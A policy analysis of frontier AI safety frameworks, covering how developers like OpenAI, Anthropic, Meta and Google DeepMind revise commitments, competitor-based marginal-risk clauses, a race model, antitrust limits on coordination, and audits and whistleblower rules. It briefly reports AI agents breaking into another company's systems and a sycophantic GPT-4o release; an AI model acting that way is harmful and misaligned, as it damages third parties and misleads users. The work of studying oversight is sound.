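A developer can explain why it revised its framework without listing each commitment it changed. Such a list lets readers check each entry against the old and new texts. In February 2026, Microsoft changed its promise to discuss improvements to its framework from every six months to at least every twelve. The changelog entry, "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", gives a reason for the change but not the old or new interval.

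That entry gives a reason for the change, so it would probably satisfy a duty to justify it. But a reader could easily assume that Microsoft had started reviewing its framework more often to comply with new laws. The obligations were presumably the yearly reviews in California and the EU. If so, a legal minimum led Microsoft to relax its own stricter promise. An entry in a proper list could have been shorter: "Framework review: every six months, now at least every twelve."

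Google DeepMind changed a threshold for models that speed up AI research. The old text mentioned progress accelerating "e.g. 2x" from the rates of 2020 to 2024, and the new text refers only to "historical rates". In its announcement, Google DeepMind described such definitions as "sharpened", although it had removed the one number an outsider could have checked. Meta was much clearer about a more important change. The company stated in its changelog that the measure for high-risk models went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

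A list of changes is also hard to verify if the old text is no longer available. Anthropic's separate compliance framework, which closely follows SB 53's wording, has an itemized changelog. According to the changelog, the company revised its risk tiers in all four risk categories in March 2026. When Zhu collected the documents, Anthropic had removed the three earlier versions from its website, so nobody could compare the old tiers with the new ones. Some companies also replace a file without changing its version number. By late March 2025, Meta had done this with version 1.1 of its framework, and the new file no longer covered models that merely match the most advanced ones.

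### Why developers revise

Developers have good reasons to change their frameworks. They wrote the first ones before anyone had much experience with such rules, and some of the numbers were guesses. Anthropic's three-month testing interval, for example, lasted about a year. Anthropic wrote when it introduced version 3.0 that it had learned a great deal about the policy's "benefits and its shortcomings" in more than two years of using it.

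A framework may also need rewriting because the risks change. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company needed an approach that went beyond its existing Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's monitoring had concentrated on the activities it considered most dangerous and had not covered every training run in which a model could use tools. The next month, OpenAI was still turning its new practices into a framework and expected them to keep changing. A law that barred developers from changing their frameworks would have preserved the old gaps along with the old promises. A signatory of the EU Code also could not obey such a law without breaching the Code, which requires a framework to stay "at least state-of-the-art".

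These are reasons to change the text, but they don't justify leaving changes out of the changelog, since a company that has thought carefully about replacing a rule can surely record which rule it replaced.

### Marked-up versions, notice and frozen rules

The easiest remedy is a redline, a copy of the new text that marks every addition and deletion. Anthropic publishes one with many versions of its framework. Zhu traced the revision from version 3.0 to 3.1 in full and found five material changes among 61 commitments. The redline showed all five, but the company's two written summaries left two of them unclear.

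Redlines don't separate important changes from minor ones. Six of the 15 marked passages in that revision were editorial, and a reader has to work out which of the others matter. In a complete rewrite, nearly everything would be marked. Anthropic did not publish a redline for version 3.0, its largest revision and the one where readers most needed help. Zhu proposes a legal duty to list each material change with its direction, and would accept a redline as a way of meeting it. Requiring both would be better, because a redline shows every change, including awkward ones, and the list can explain those that are complicated. Developers should also have to keep every old version online.

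Even a perfect list of changes may arrive after the release they affected. A second remedy is to require notice, so that a weaker rule takes effect only some weeks after the developer publishes it. Regulators and the company's own staff would then have time to object. The notice requirement would have to exempt improvements, because developers sometimes need to tighten safeguards immediately. On August 7, for example, OpenAI determined that Astra might have critical hacking abilities and extended its monitoring to all use of the model with tools, a step that should not have to wait a month. But 54 of the 306 changes to existing commitments strengthened them in some ways and weakened them in others, and companies would be tempted to call such changes improvements. A regulator could follow Zhu's rule and treat them as weakenings.

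The third remedy is to keep the old text in force for models already under evaluation. OpenAI announced its plan to revise the Preparedness Framework while it was still assessing Astra. Two weeks later, it classified Astra as Critical under the existing text. OpenAI was right to classify the model before revising the framework, but no law would have prevented it from changing the definition of "Critical" first.

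A freeze needs a starting date that the developer cannot easily move. The start of the final evaluation is too late, because by then the developer may have seen worrying early results. In Europe, a better date might be the day the developer notifies the Commission that a training run will cross the computing threshold. The developer could still apply stricter rules adopted after that date, but would need a regulator's consent to use weaker ones.

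The freeze would add some paperwork. Anthropic issued four new versions of its policy between April 2 and July 8, 2026, so a company revising at that pace might have to follow different versions for different models. The freeze could end once the developer has made its first release decision on the model. Later re-evaluations would then use the current version, so a model that stays on sale for years would not remain under outdated rules.

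None of these remedies would stop a developer from writing a weaker framework for its next model, for instance in response to a rival that has relaxed its own. The Code's "state-of-the-art" requirement gives the AI Office some grounds to object if a company drops a safeguard that other developers have shown to be workable. The state laws have no equivalent. In California, a company can meet all the legal requirements for a revision by openly listing every promise it has weakened and giving its reasons within 30 days.

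## When a competitor launches first

Some frameworks already let a rival's launch influence the release decision, so a developer does not always have to rewrite its framework to keep up. They do this by considering marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what already exists, as opposed to the model's total risk. If criminals can already get help with a cyberattack from one company's product, a second product that gives the same help may add little risk.

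### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has had a section on marginal risk since April 2025. It applies if another frontier developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capability, the framework's two levels of danger, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area of capability, on four conditions:

- It has "rigorously" confirmed that the other developer has done this.
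- It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

A rival's carelessness about hacking would therefore not justify OpenAI weakening its safeguards on biology. But OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the conditions, and the framework does not define a "meaningful" increase in risk. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause was one of the most criticized parts of the new framework.

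Under another, less noticed passage, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other companies' deployments as one factor when it judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough. The four conditions do not apply to this judgment, so a rival's launch could change an ordinary release decision without any public acknowledgment.

A competitor's release does not change OpenAI's capability thresholds. The High threshold for biology compares a model with the tools available in 2021, so a dangerous model does not count as less dangerous because a competitor has released a similar one. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons similarly uses a hypothetical baseline in which the best AI models available are those of 2023.

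The clause still appears to be in effect. OpenAI applied the existing framework to Astra in September and had not published its planned rewrite of the framework by early December. OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause, and using it properly would have required an announcement.

### Other frameworks and the law

Anthropic has changed its policy on this point more than once. Under the 2023 version, it expected to loosen its limits only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI recklessly, and in consultation with governments. By version 2.2, in May 2025, the company allowed itself to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Both versions also committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in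 place in time, a commitment described in GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

The current version, 3.4, turns this around. Anthropic makes some of its strongest commitments only if its rivals' position allows it to keep them. Anthropic sets out three scenarios:

| Scenario | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
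| All competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make that strong argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it does |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

"Highly capable" is a demanding standard, roughly a model that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. The table also doesn't cover the case where one competitor is close behind and careless. Anthropic then has no clear lead and its competitors do not all have strong safeguards, so neither commitment to delay applies. A company is under the most pressure to hurry in this situation. Anthropic still promises some protections whatever others do, including its existing safeguards against known chemical and biological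 weapons, and says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the table does not cover.

Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework described its safeguards partly as recommendations for the whole industry, and said the company's own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too. Under version 1.1 of Meta's framework, which Meta has since replaced, a model reached the highest level of risk only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If another company's model could already enable that scenario, Meta's model might fall below the threshold.

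xAI's framework of August 2025 relied more on fixed test scores. For instance, the company would accept a model that answered fewer than one in 20 of its restricted queries. A limit like this does not move when a competitor launches, though the company can still change the number.

The EU Code of Practice takes other firms' models into account mainly in its security rules. A developer is exempt from the Code's duty to protect a model against theft if the model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This is sensible, since a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one anyone can download, and nobody can withdraw the downloadable model later. The exemption does not cover release, where the Code's acceptance criteria concern the risk from the developer's own model. A signatory that lowered its safeguards to match a rival would still have to show that the remaining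 risk was acceptable.

California's SB 53 excludes from its definition of catastrophic risk information that a model gives out if people can find it in substantially similar form elsewhere, but only from "a source other than a foundation model". A company can therefore rely on this exclusion if the information is in a textbook, but not if the only other source is a competitor's chatbot. The statute still lets large developers set their own thresholds, and it does not forbid them from writing frameworks that take rivals into account when deciding what to do about a risk.

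### The argument for adjusting

Anthropic gives the fullest version of the argument in the introduction to its policy. It argues that the risk to society depends on all developers combined. If one developer pauses to improve its safeguards while the others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace of development, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

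A leading company may also be able to improve its rivals' practices. In his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a "Race to the Top". When a job candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the candidate to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He believes this works best for the leading company, and admits that leading also speeds up the whole field. On this view, a company that fell far behind after a long delay could lose influence over its rivals' behavior as well as revenue.

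The argument is strongest when the danger is already permanent. If a model with downloadable weights gives detailed help with a certain kind of attack, a hosted model that gives the same help to the same people adds very little risk, and withholding that help may mainly deprive defenders. Most launches are less clear-cut than this.

A company can repair or withdraw a hosted model within days, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. If another developer had lowered its own safeguards in response to such a model, the danger it was responding to would no longer exist. OpenAI's clause has no rule for raising its safeguards again.

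**The competitor's product may also have fewer users.** This matters more for accidents than for misuse by determined criminals, who will seek out the most helpful product. If a small company's agent sometimes breaks into other people's systems, the harm depends on how many copies are running. A similar agent from a company with hundreds of millions of users could cause far more harm, which would add to the harm from the first agent. Marginal risk is therefore a poor guide to loss of control, even where it works reasonably well for misuse.

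**A safer second model can still add risk.** Suppose the rival's safeguards fail against 50 of every 1,000 attackers, and OpenAI's would fail against 30. OpenAI would meet the condition that its safeguards be more protective. If the same tricks defeat both models, its launch adds no successful attackers, because all 30 had already succeeded with the rival's model. If the failures are independent, 3% of the 950 attackers who failed with the rival's model succeed with OpenAI's. The number who succeed then rises from 50 to about 79, an increase of 57%. To judge the marginal risk, OpenAI would have to know how much the two models' weaknesses overlap.

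**A company can't easily measure how dangerous a rival's model is.** It can normally test only the released product, with its filters on. SecureBio found the weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals only because OpenAI had supplied a variant without the biological filters. Without such a variant, a company has to rely on what its rival chooses to publish.

The company judging whether lower safeguards would be harmless also profits from concluding that they would be. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei's concern about a race to the bottom, but points out that Amodei's company is currently winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Even a sincere executive can read ambiguous evidence in the company's favor. When several companies judge separately, the most optimistic one tends to act first. If each of five firms has a 20% chance of wrongly concluding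 that lower safeguards would be harmless, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). If one does, its launch becomes part of the baseline for the other four.

### How small increases compound

The moving baseline creates a problem even if every company measures perfectly. Suppose that five developers each follow a rule allowing a launch to add up to 10% to the existing risk, and that each uses the whole allowance. If the risk starts at 100, it grows as follows:

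| Launch | Risk before | Risk after | Increase the developer sees | Increase since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 110 | 10% | 10% |
| Second | 110 | 121 | 10% | 21% |
| Third | 121 | 133 | 10% | 33% |
| Fourth | 133 | 146 | 10% | 46% |
| Fifth | 146 | 161 | 10% | 61% |

After five launches, the total risk is 1.1⁵ = 1.61 times the original. Each developer can truthfully report adding only 10%, and none has broken the rule. After eight such launches, the risk would have more than doubled.

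These figures are illustrative, and a real launch might add far less than 10%. It might also reduce some risks, because defenders use the same models to find and repair weaknesses. If each launch raised the risk by 10% and better defenses then cut it by 5%, five launches would raise the total by about 25% instead of 61%. But a developer that relies on better defenses would need evidence that defenders make the repairs before attackers use the new model.

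One remedy is to measure every launch against the same starting point, as OpenAI's 2021 baseline and Anthropic's 2023 baseline do for some capabilities. If the limit were 25% above the original level, the third launch in the table would fail. However, the first two launches would have used up most of the allowance, so a shared limit would give every developer a reason to launch early. A limit on each model's own risk avoids this, although five models that each meet the limit are still more dangerous together than one.

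### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models mathematically how competition affects safety. In the model, n teams compete to build a single transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of c − s wins. The winner's AI avoids disaster with probability s.

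A team values its own safe victory at 1, any disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

The authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team could do better by changing its own choice alone. When nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, every team chooses

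s = μ ÷ (n × e)

up to a maximum of 1. Safety falls as the number of teams rises because each team is less likely to win, and so gains less from making its own AI safe. Giving up some safety still buys the same improvement in its chance of winning. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams would each choose a safety level of 0.5, and five teams 0.2. The probability of disaster rises from 50% to 80%.

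Information can make this worse. When all the capabilities are public, the leading team only has to worry about the runner-up. If it leads by Δ, it can afford a safety level of

s = Δ ÷ e

again up to 1. If it were any more careful, the runner-up would gain by cutting its own safety and overtaking. With the same values as before, the average lead is one third with two teams and one sixth with five, so the average probability of disaster is 67% or 83%. Teams that know they are close have a stronger reason to cut corners than teams that are guessing.

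This result is a reason to be careful about what companies disclose. According to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI has decided to publish how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, has changed over time, so that developers have a common basis for comparison. In the race model, that could increase the danger by showing rivals how close they are. But the model covers only information about capability. Evidence about safeguards could have the opposite effect, since some of Anthropic's commitments apply only if it has strong evidence that its competitors are careful. Confidential reports, such as those the AI Office receives, would let a regulator compare companies without revealing to them who is ahead.

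Unlike the teams in the model, real AI companies have no single finish line. A company that launches second can still win customers or launch again a month later. Companies can also see what their rivals do and respond, whereas the teams choose once. Safety has commercial value outside the model, because a business may refuse to buy an agent that ignores its instructions. The model also leaves out the risk of being sued or fined for carelessness. These differences probably make the real race less dangerous than the formulas suggest. The formulas fit best if one company expects a decisive and lasting advantage from being first, for example by building an AI that can improve itself. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (September 2026) lists building an automated AI researcher as part of the company's first goal.

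### Has rivalry changed real launches?

There is some evidence that competition has shortened safety testing, mostly from journalists' interviews with people inside the companies. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that OpenAI's executives had wanted to launch GPT-4o before Google's developer conference that May, and that safety staff had nine days for their tests. OpenAI conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams but denied cutting corners. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that testers of OpenAI's newest models were getting days, down from months, and that people familiar with the process blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation, which could be true even if competitive pressure also played a part.

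Later that year, Google's Gemini 3 outperformed OpenAI's models on many tests, and Sam Altman declared a "code red". The Verge reported that OpenAI had brought forward the launch of GPT-5.2, which came out on December 11. An OpenAI executive said the code red was not the reason for the date. Even if the code red was the reason, an earlier launch does not prove the company skipped any safety tests.

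Anthropic's February 2026 revision is better documented because the company explained it in writing. Anthropic had committed to reducing its own models' risk to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. It dropped that commitment and cited other developers' behavior as the reason. It did so in anticipation of a careless rival, before one had forced the change.

Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and gained a large lead with consumers. Anthropic's decision shows that a company can wait, but it also supports the argument that waiting can let a competitor take the market.

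Constantin reported that in August 2026, OpenAI paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning meant for deployment and put its largest frontier run on hold. OpenAI later paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, a decision it said put it at a competitive disadvantage, and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. On November 30, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

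The pauses are recent, and the circumstances were unusual. OpenAI paused after its agents had broken into another company, when carrying on as before would also have hurt OpenAI. Anthropic paused while it was ahead, and the race model predicts that a company is best able to be careful when it leads. Anthropic's pause would also fit the first scenario in its table. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in November that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. If that part was the threshold for automated research, Anthropic's commitments about competitors now apply to its newest models. A better test of those commitments would be a pause by a company whose rival had just overtaken it.

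### Four possible rules

| Rule | Who judges | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore rivals | The developer, against a fixed limit | The limit does not drift upward | A careful company may lose ground |
| Adjust with a regulator's consent | A public authority | The judge has no stake in the launch | Needs skilled staff and quick decisions |
| Adjust under published conditions | The developer | Fast, and open to criticism | The judge profits from the answer |
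| Coordinate | Several developers together | Waiting costs each of them less | Antitrust law, and companies that stay out |

The simplest rule is to ignore rivals, which is close to what the EU Code requires. This prevents each launch from raising the limit for the next, and a company doesn't have to measure anyone else's model. But a company that expects to lose its position may rewrite the rule, as Anthropic did after about two and a half years, so the rule's strength depends on what limits the company's ability to rewrite it. A company cannot rewrite the EU Code, but it could leave the Code and try to show compliance with the AI Act another way.

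Requiring a regulator's consent would allow exceptions without leaving the decision to the company that benefits. The AI Office is unusually well placed to decide, because it receives confidential Model Reports from competing developers, including test results with and without safeguards, and could compare two models in a way that neither company can. No American state has comparable evidence. The office could also restrict or recall the careless rival's model, removing the second company's reason to lower its own standards. However, it does not currently approve releases, and a slow answer would be of little use to a company whose rival has just launched.

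OpenAI's clause permits adjustment under published conditions. These are better than none, particularly the duty to announce the adjustment, which lets outsiders object. OpenAI could strengthen them without much difficulty by publishing the evidence about the rival's model, measuring the added risk from a fixed date, and letting the adjustment lapse once the rival repairs or withdraws its model. It could also apply the same conditions whenever the Safety Advisory Group counts another company's deployment as baseline risk. California could enforce these conditions only if they were part of OpenAI's newer governance framework, which is the one the company has designated under SB 53.

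For now, the most defensible arrangement is probably a fixed limit by default, with exceptions only where a regulator has the evidence to judge them. Where no regulator does, a company that insists on adjusting its limit should at least have to do so publicly. These rules don't remove the competitive pressure, because a careful company that waits alone is still at a disadvantage, and only coordination addresses that directly.

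### Coordination and antitrust law

In September 2026, Amodei published the first part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for the industry to slow down. He asked companies to give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees, and committed Anthropic to doing so. He also asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors could discuss safety. Governments would have to permit these talks but could stay out of them. Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that, within a day, Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match the commitment on evaluators.

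On September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs in Buist v. Anthropic allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, in breach of section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrain trade. They want an injunction and treble damages (three times the loss they can prove).

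*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a complaint built almost entirely from public statements. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's response as an acceptance. Two days after the essay, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or new legislation. The next day, its policy chief disclosed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that asking for a waiver shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without one shows intent. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

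If AI companies agreed to delay their launches, a US court could reject safety as a defense under antitrust law, even if the danger were real. In 1978, the Supreme Court considered a professional society's rule that stopped engineers from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The court rejected this defense because the Sherman Act does not let competitors decide for themselves that competition is harmful.

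The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement. A company may decide on its own to slow down, even if it hopes others will follow, and competitors may jointly ask Congress for a law. Similar public statements might not reflect an agreement. The companies' weeks of private work together could be stronger evidence of one, depending on what they discussed.

The legal risk also depends on what the companies coordinate. Sharing a new jailbreak so that everyone can block it does not restrict anyone's product. Agreeing on a common testing method is also fairly safe, and courts usually weigh the benefits of industry standards against their harm to competition. An agreement on when to launch, or on how capable a model may be, is much closer to an agreement to limit output, which courts treat with suspicion. Unfortunately, these agreements would also do the most to relieve the pressure to hurry. OpenAI's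 *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, calls for shared standards and for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It does not specify the first limit. A specific limit would be more useful for safety, but also easier for a plaintiff to describe as a restraint on competition.

A waiver would give companies limited protection. The Justice Department can tell them that it does not intend to sue over a particular plan, but only Congress could stop consumers from suing. An existing statute limits plaintiffs to their actual losses when they sue research ventures or standards bodies that have notified the government. It would probably cover joint work on safety tests, but not a shared launch calendar.

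The EU has no equivalent waiver because it abolished individual exemptions in 2004. Constantin notes that the only soft safe harbor it has since created for standards among competitors covers sustainability. Companies must assess for themselves whether an agreement's benefits outweigh its harm to competition, and defend that assessment if the Commission or a court disagrees.

In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) consider the request for an exemption a ruse and prefer structured safety talks. Their suspicion is reasonable, because the few leading companies could use a vague exemption to protect their position against newer ones. They would have less opportunity to do so in talks limited to test methods, incidents and safeguards, with officials present and a public record. But companies could not lawfully use such talks to agree on which of them would wait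 for the others.

Legislation could apply the same limit to every developer without requiring them to agree among themselves. Amodei's November essay outlines a law of this kind, including "speed limits" on AI systems that improve themselves. A national law would not bind foreign competitors, which is why the plan in his first essay also included coordination with China.

Until there is such a law, companies can make their own conditional promises, like those in Anthropic's table, though even these carry some legal risk. Anthropic promises to delay if all its competitors show that they are careful, and plaintiffs who read a public essay as an offer could read that promise the same way. The promise will be easier to defend if it depends on the strength of a competitor's safeguards and Anthropic responds by improving its own, than if the condition or the response depends on a competitor's launch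 date.

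## How breaches are found and what follows

SB 53 gives California no regular way to detect breaches. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, expects enforcement to depend on press reports, tips from whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. Illinois will add annual audits in 2028, and the EU's AI Office can already inspect models.

| How a breach comes to light | Who looks, and at what | What it would probably miss |
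|---|---|---|
| Audit | A firm the developer hires, using internal documents | A weak rule that the developer followed |
| Inspection | The AI Office: documents and the model itself. State attorneys general: what a subpoena produces | Anything officials do not know to ask for |
| Whistleblower | An employee: whatever the job gives access to | Faults that nobody inside has noticed, or that staff are afraid to report |
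| Outside researcher | Anyone: public products and documents. Invited testers: what the developer allows | Internal use and unpublished results |
| Incident | The victim: traces in its own systems | Breaches that have not yet hurt anyone |

These routes depend on one another. For instance, an attorney general can demand a particular test log only after learning that it exists, and would usually have to learn this from an employee or an auditor.

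### The Illinois audit

A large developer must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first counts as large. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls this the first such requirement in the United States.

The Illinois General Assembly limited the audit to the section of the law that covers the safety framework, transparency reports, summaries of internal-use risk and the ban on false statements. The duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so an auditor would not necessarily check whether a company reported an incident within 72 hours. The audit would cover that deadline if the company had written it into its framework.

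The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and recommend improvements. The report must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible for safety have real authority. For example, an auditor could report that the executive meant to approve releases learned of one from its announcement.

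Auditors get access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. The developer may forbid them to copy documents or take notes, and may require them to read the materials on its premises. The law does not mention interviews with staff or a right to run tests on the model. An auditor could therefore compare a system card with the company's records, but might have to negotiate to repeat a test whose result looked suspicious.

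Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. But the developer chooses the auditor, pays it, and can choose another one next year. The law does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an auditor could also sell advice to the developer. Federal law is stricter with the auditors of public companies, who cannot sell their clients many kinds of consulting and must rotate the lead partner off after five years.

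The market will also be small. Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to qualify at first, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety, and safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence. An auditor with only three or four possible clients has a strong incentive to please each of them.

Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. If those officials ask for the report, the law entitles them only to a redacted version. The developer must keep the full text for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years, so investigators could seek it later. The law sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports may not appear until well after January 2028.

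A critical audit report carries no penalty in itself, but a deviation it describes may be a violation. Cooley, a law firm, warns companies that audit reports could guide regulators and become evidence in lawsuits. It advises them to review how legal privilege applies to the audit. This is ordinary legal advice, but a company that follows it may keep its most candid analysis from the auditor.

### Following a framework and having a good one

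Suppose a company promises to ask each new model 20 questions about pathogens and to release any model that refuses at least 15. One model refuses 16, and the company releases it. The auditor would have to report full compliance, even though the model gave four dangerous answers and 20 questions are far too few to show much.

*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, treats the audit in the Illinois law as a check on whether a developer follows its own framework. Cooley describes a more demanding audit, which would verify that safeguards work. The law's text mostly supports the narrower reading, because it requires a framework to describe the company's approach to thresholds and safeguards but sets no minimum for either. Americans for Responsible Innovation criticizes SB 53 for the same omission. Under that law, a company could publish a framework saying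 that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant.

A good argument for starting with the narrow audit is that experts still disagree about which safety tests are adequate, so an auditor who judged adequacy would often replace the developer's opinion with another private opinion. Several technology trade groups opposed even the narrow version as premature because there were no certified auditors, agreed methods or settled standards. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights answers that the 2028 start leaves time to develop them and that the requirement will create demand for auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill. New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement in the RAISE Act, but negotiators dropped it from the final text.

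However, compliance audits give developers a reason to make vague promises. The center quotes one developer's commitment that "we may also solicit external expert input", which no company could break. A developer can fail its audit if it promises 500 attacks on every new version and runs fewer, but it probably can't fail if it promises only "appropriate" testing. Auditors could weaken this incentive by listing every commitment that was too vague to check. The center suggests that the Illinois agency publish nonbinding guidance on what makes an audit adequate, and that other states set substantive standards for frameworks. Ziosi likewise treats the level of detail in frameworks as a choice that California has to make early.

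European regulators have more grounds for judging adequacy. The Code of Practice requires a developer to show that the risk from its model is acceptable, and the AI Office can question that conclusion even if the developer followed every step of its framework.

### Auditors under the White House accord

American companies may have outside auditors before Illinois requires them. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an agreement with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the agreement as voluntary.

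On December 3, the companies' leaders and the chairs of the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's main goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to hire external safety auditors by December 31. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) reports that deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January.

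The accord is nonbinding, so a company that misses a deadline breaks no law. A company can meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor, even if the auditor has not yet examined anything. Four weeks is a short time to choose a firm for such unfamiliar work.

The accord could still matter because monitoring model safety is potentially broader than checking compliance with a framework, and the first auditors may develop methods that Illinois can use. A company could also make its promise enforceable in California by adding it to its safety framework, at least until it revised the framework.

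### Inspectors and outside researchers

Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts it appoints. The AI Act allows it to request access to the model through its API or other technical means, including source code. An inspector with this access can test whether a model behaves as its Model Report describes, which an Illinois auditor may not be able to do. The inspector still needs the skill to get the model to reveal dangerous abilities, and will usually be testing a model that is already on the market.

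SB 53 gives California officials no comparable right to test a model. The attorney general can issue subpoenas, but these may yield little useful information. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

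Outside researchers can start investigating without a subpoena, but they usually have less information. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks changes to AI companies' policies, alleged that OpenAI had breached SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment at that level, and that the company had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, which it did not believe this model had. The company told Fortune that it was confident it had complied with the law.

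The Midas Project could make this complaint because both the framework and the system card were public. But readers could not determine how autonomous the model was, because OpenAI held most of the evidence. If the framework was ambiguous, OpenAI benefited from an ambiguity it had written. California does not appear to have brought a case over the release.

### Whistleblowers

Employees may know things that don't appear in any document an auditor would read, such as which test a manager dropped before a launch. Illinois will bar developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who has reasonable cause to report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. California already has similar protection.

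In Illinois, a large developer must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to each person who uses it, and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter. An executive accused by an employee does not receive that employee's report. New York's frontier AI law has no whistleblower provisions, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* notes, although the state's general labor law protects some reports.

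Critics think California's whistleblower protection is too narrow. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments to SB 53 reduced the number of people who qualify and weakened other safeguards. The law covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That includes a safety tester, but perhaps not a product engineer who notices that someone has altered a test log. The gap is smaller in Illinois, where the law preserves other employees' rights under the state's general Whistleblower Act.

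The high threshold for catastrophic risk is also hard for employees to apply. Someone who sees an agent break into one company's servers has to judge whether that points to a danger of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. The law protects employees who make reasonable mistakes, but few would want to risk their careers on that protection.

The law also limits whom an employee can tell. The Illinois list consists of state officials, federal authorities, managers and colleagues with the authority to investigate or fix the problem, and it excludes journalists and private evaluators. One reason to restrict the list is that details of a security weakness could help an attacker if they spread, but some private evaluators already work with developers on these problems.

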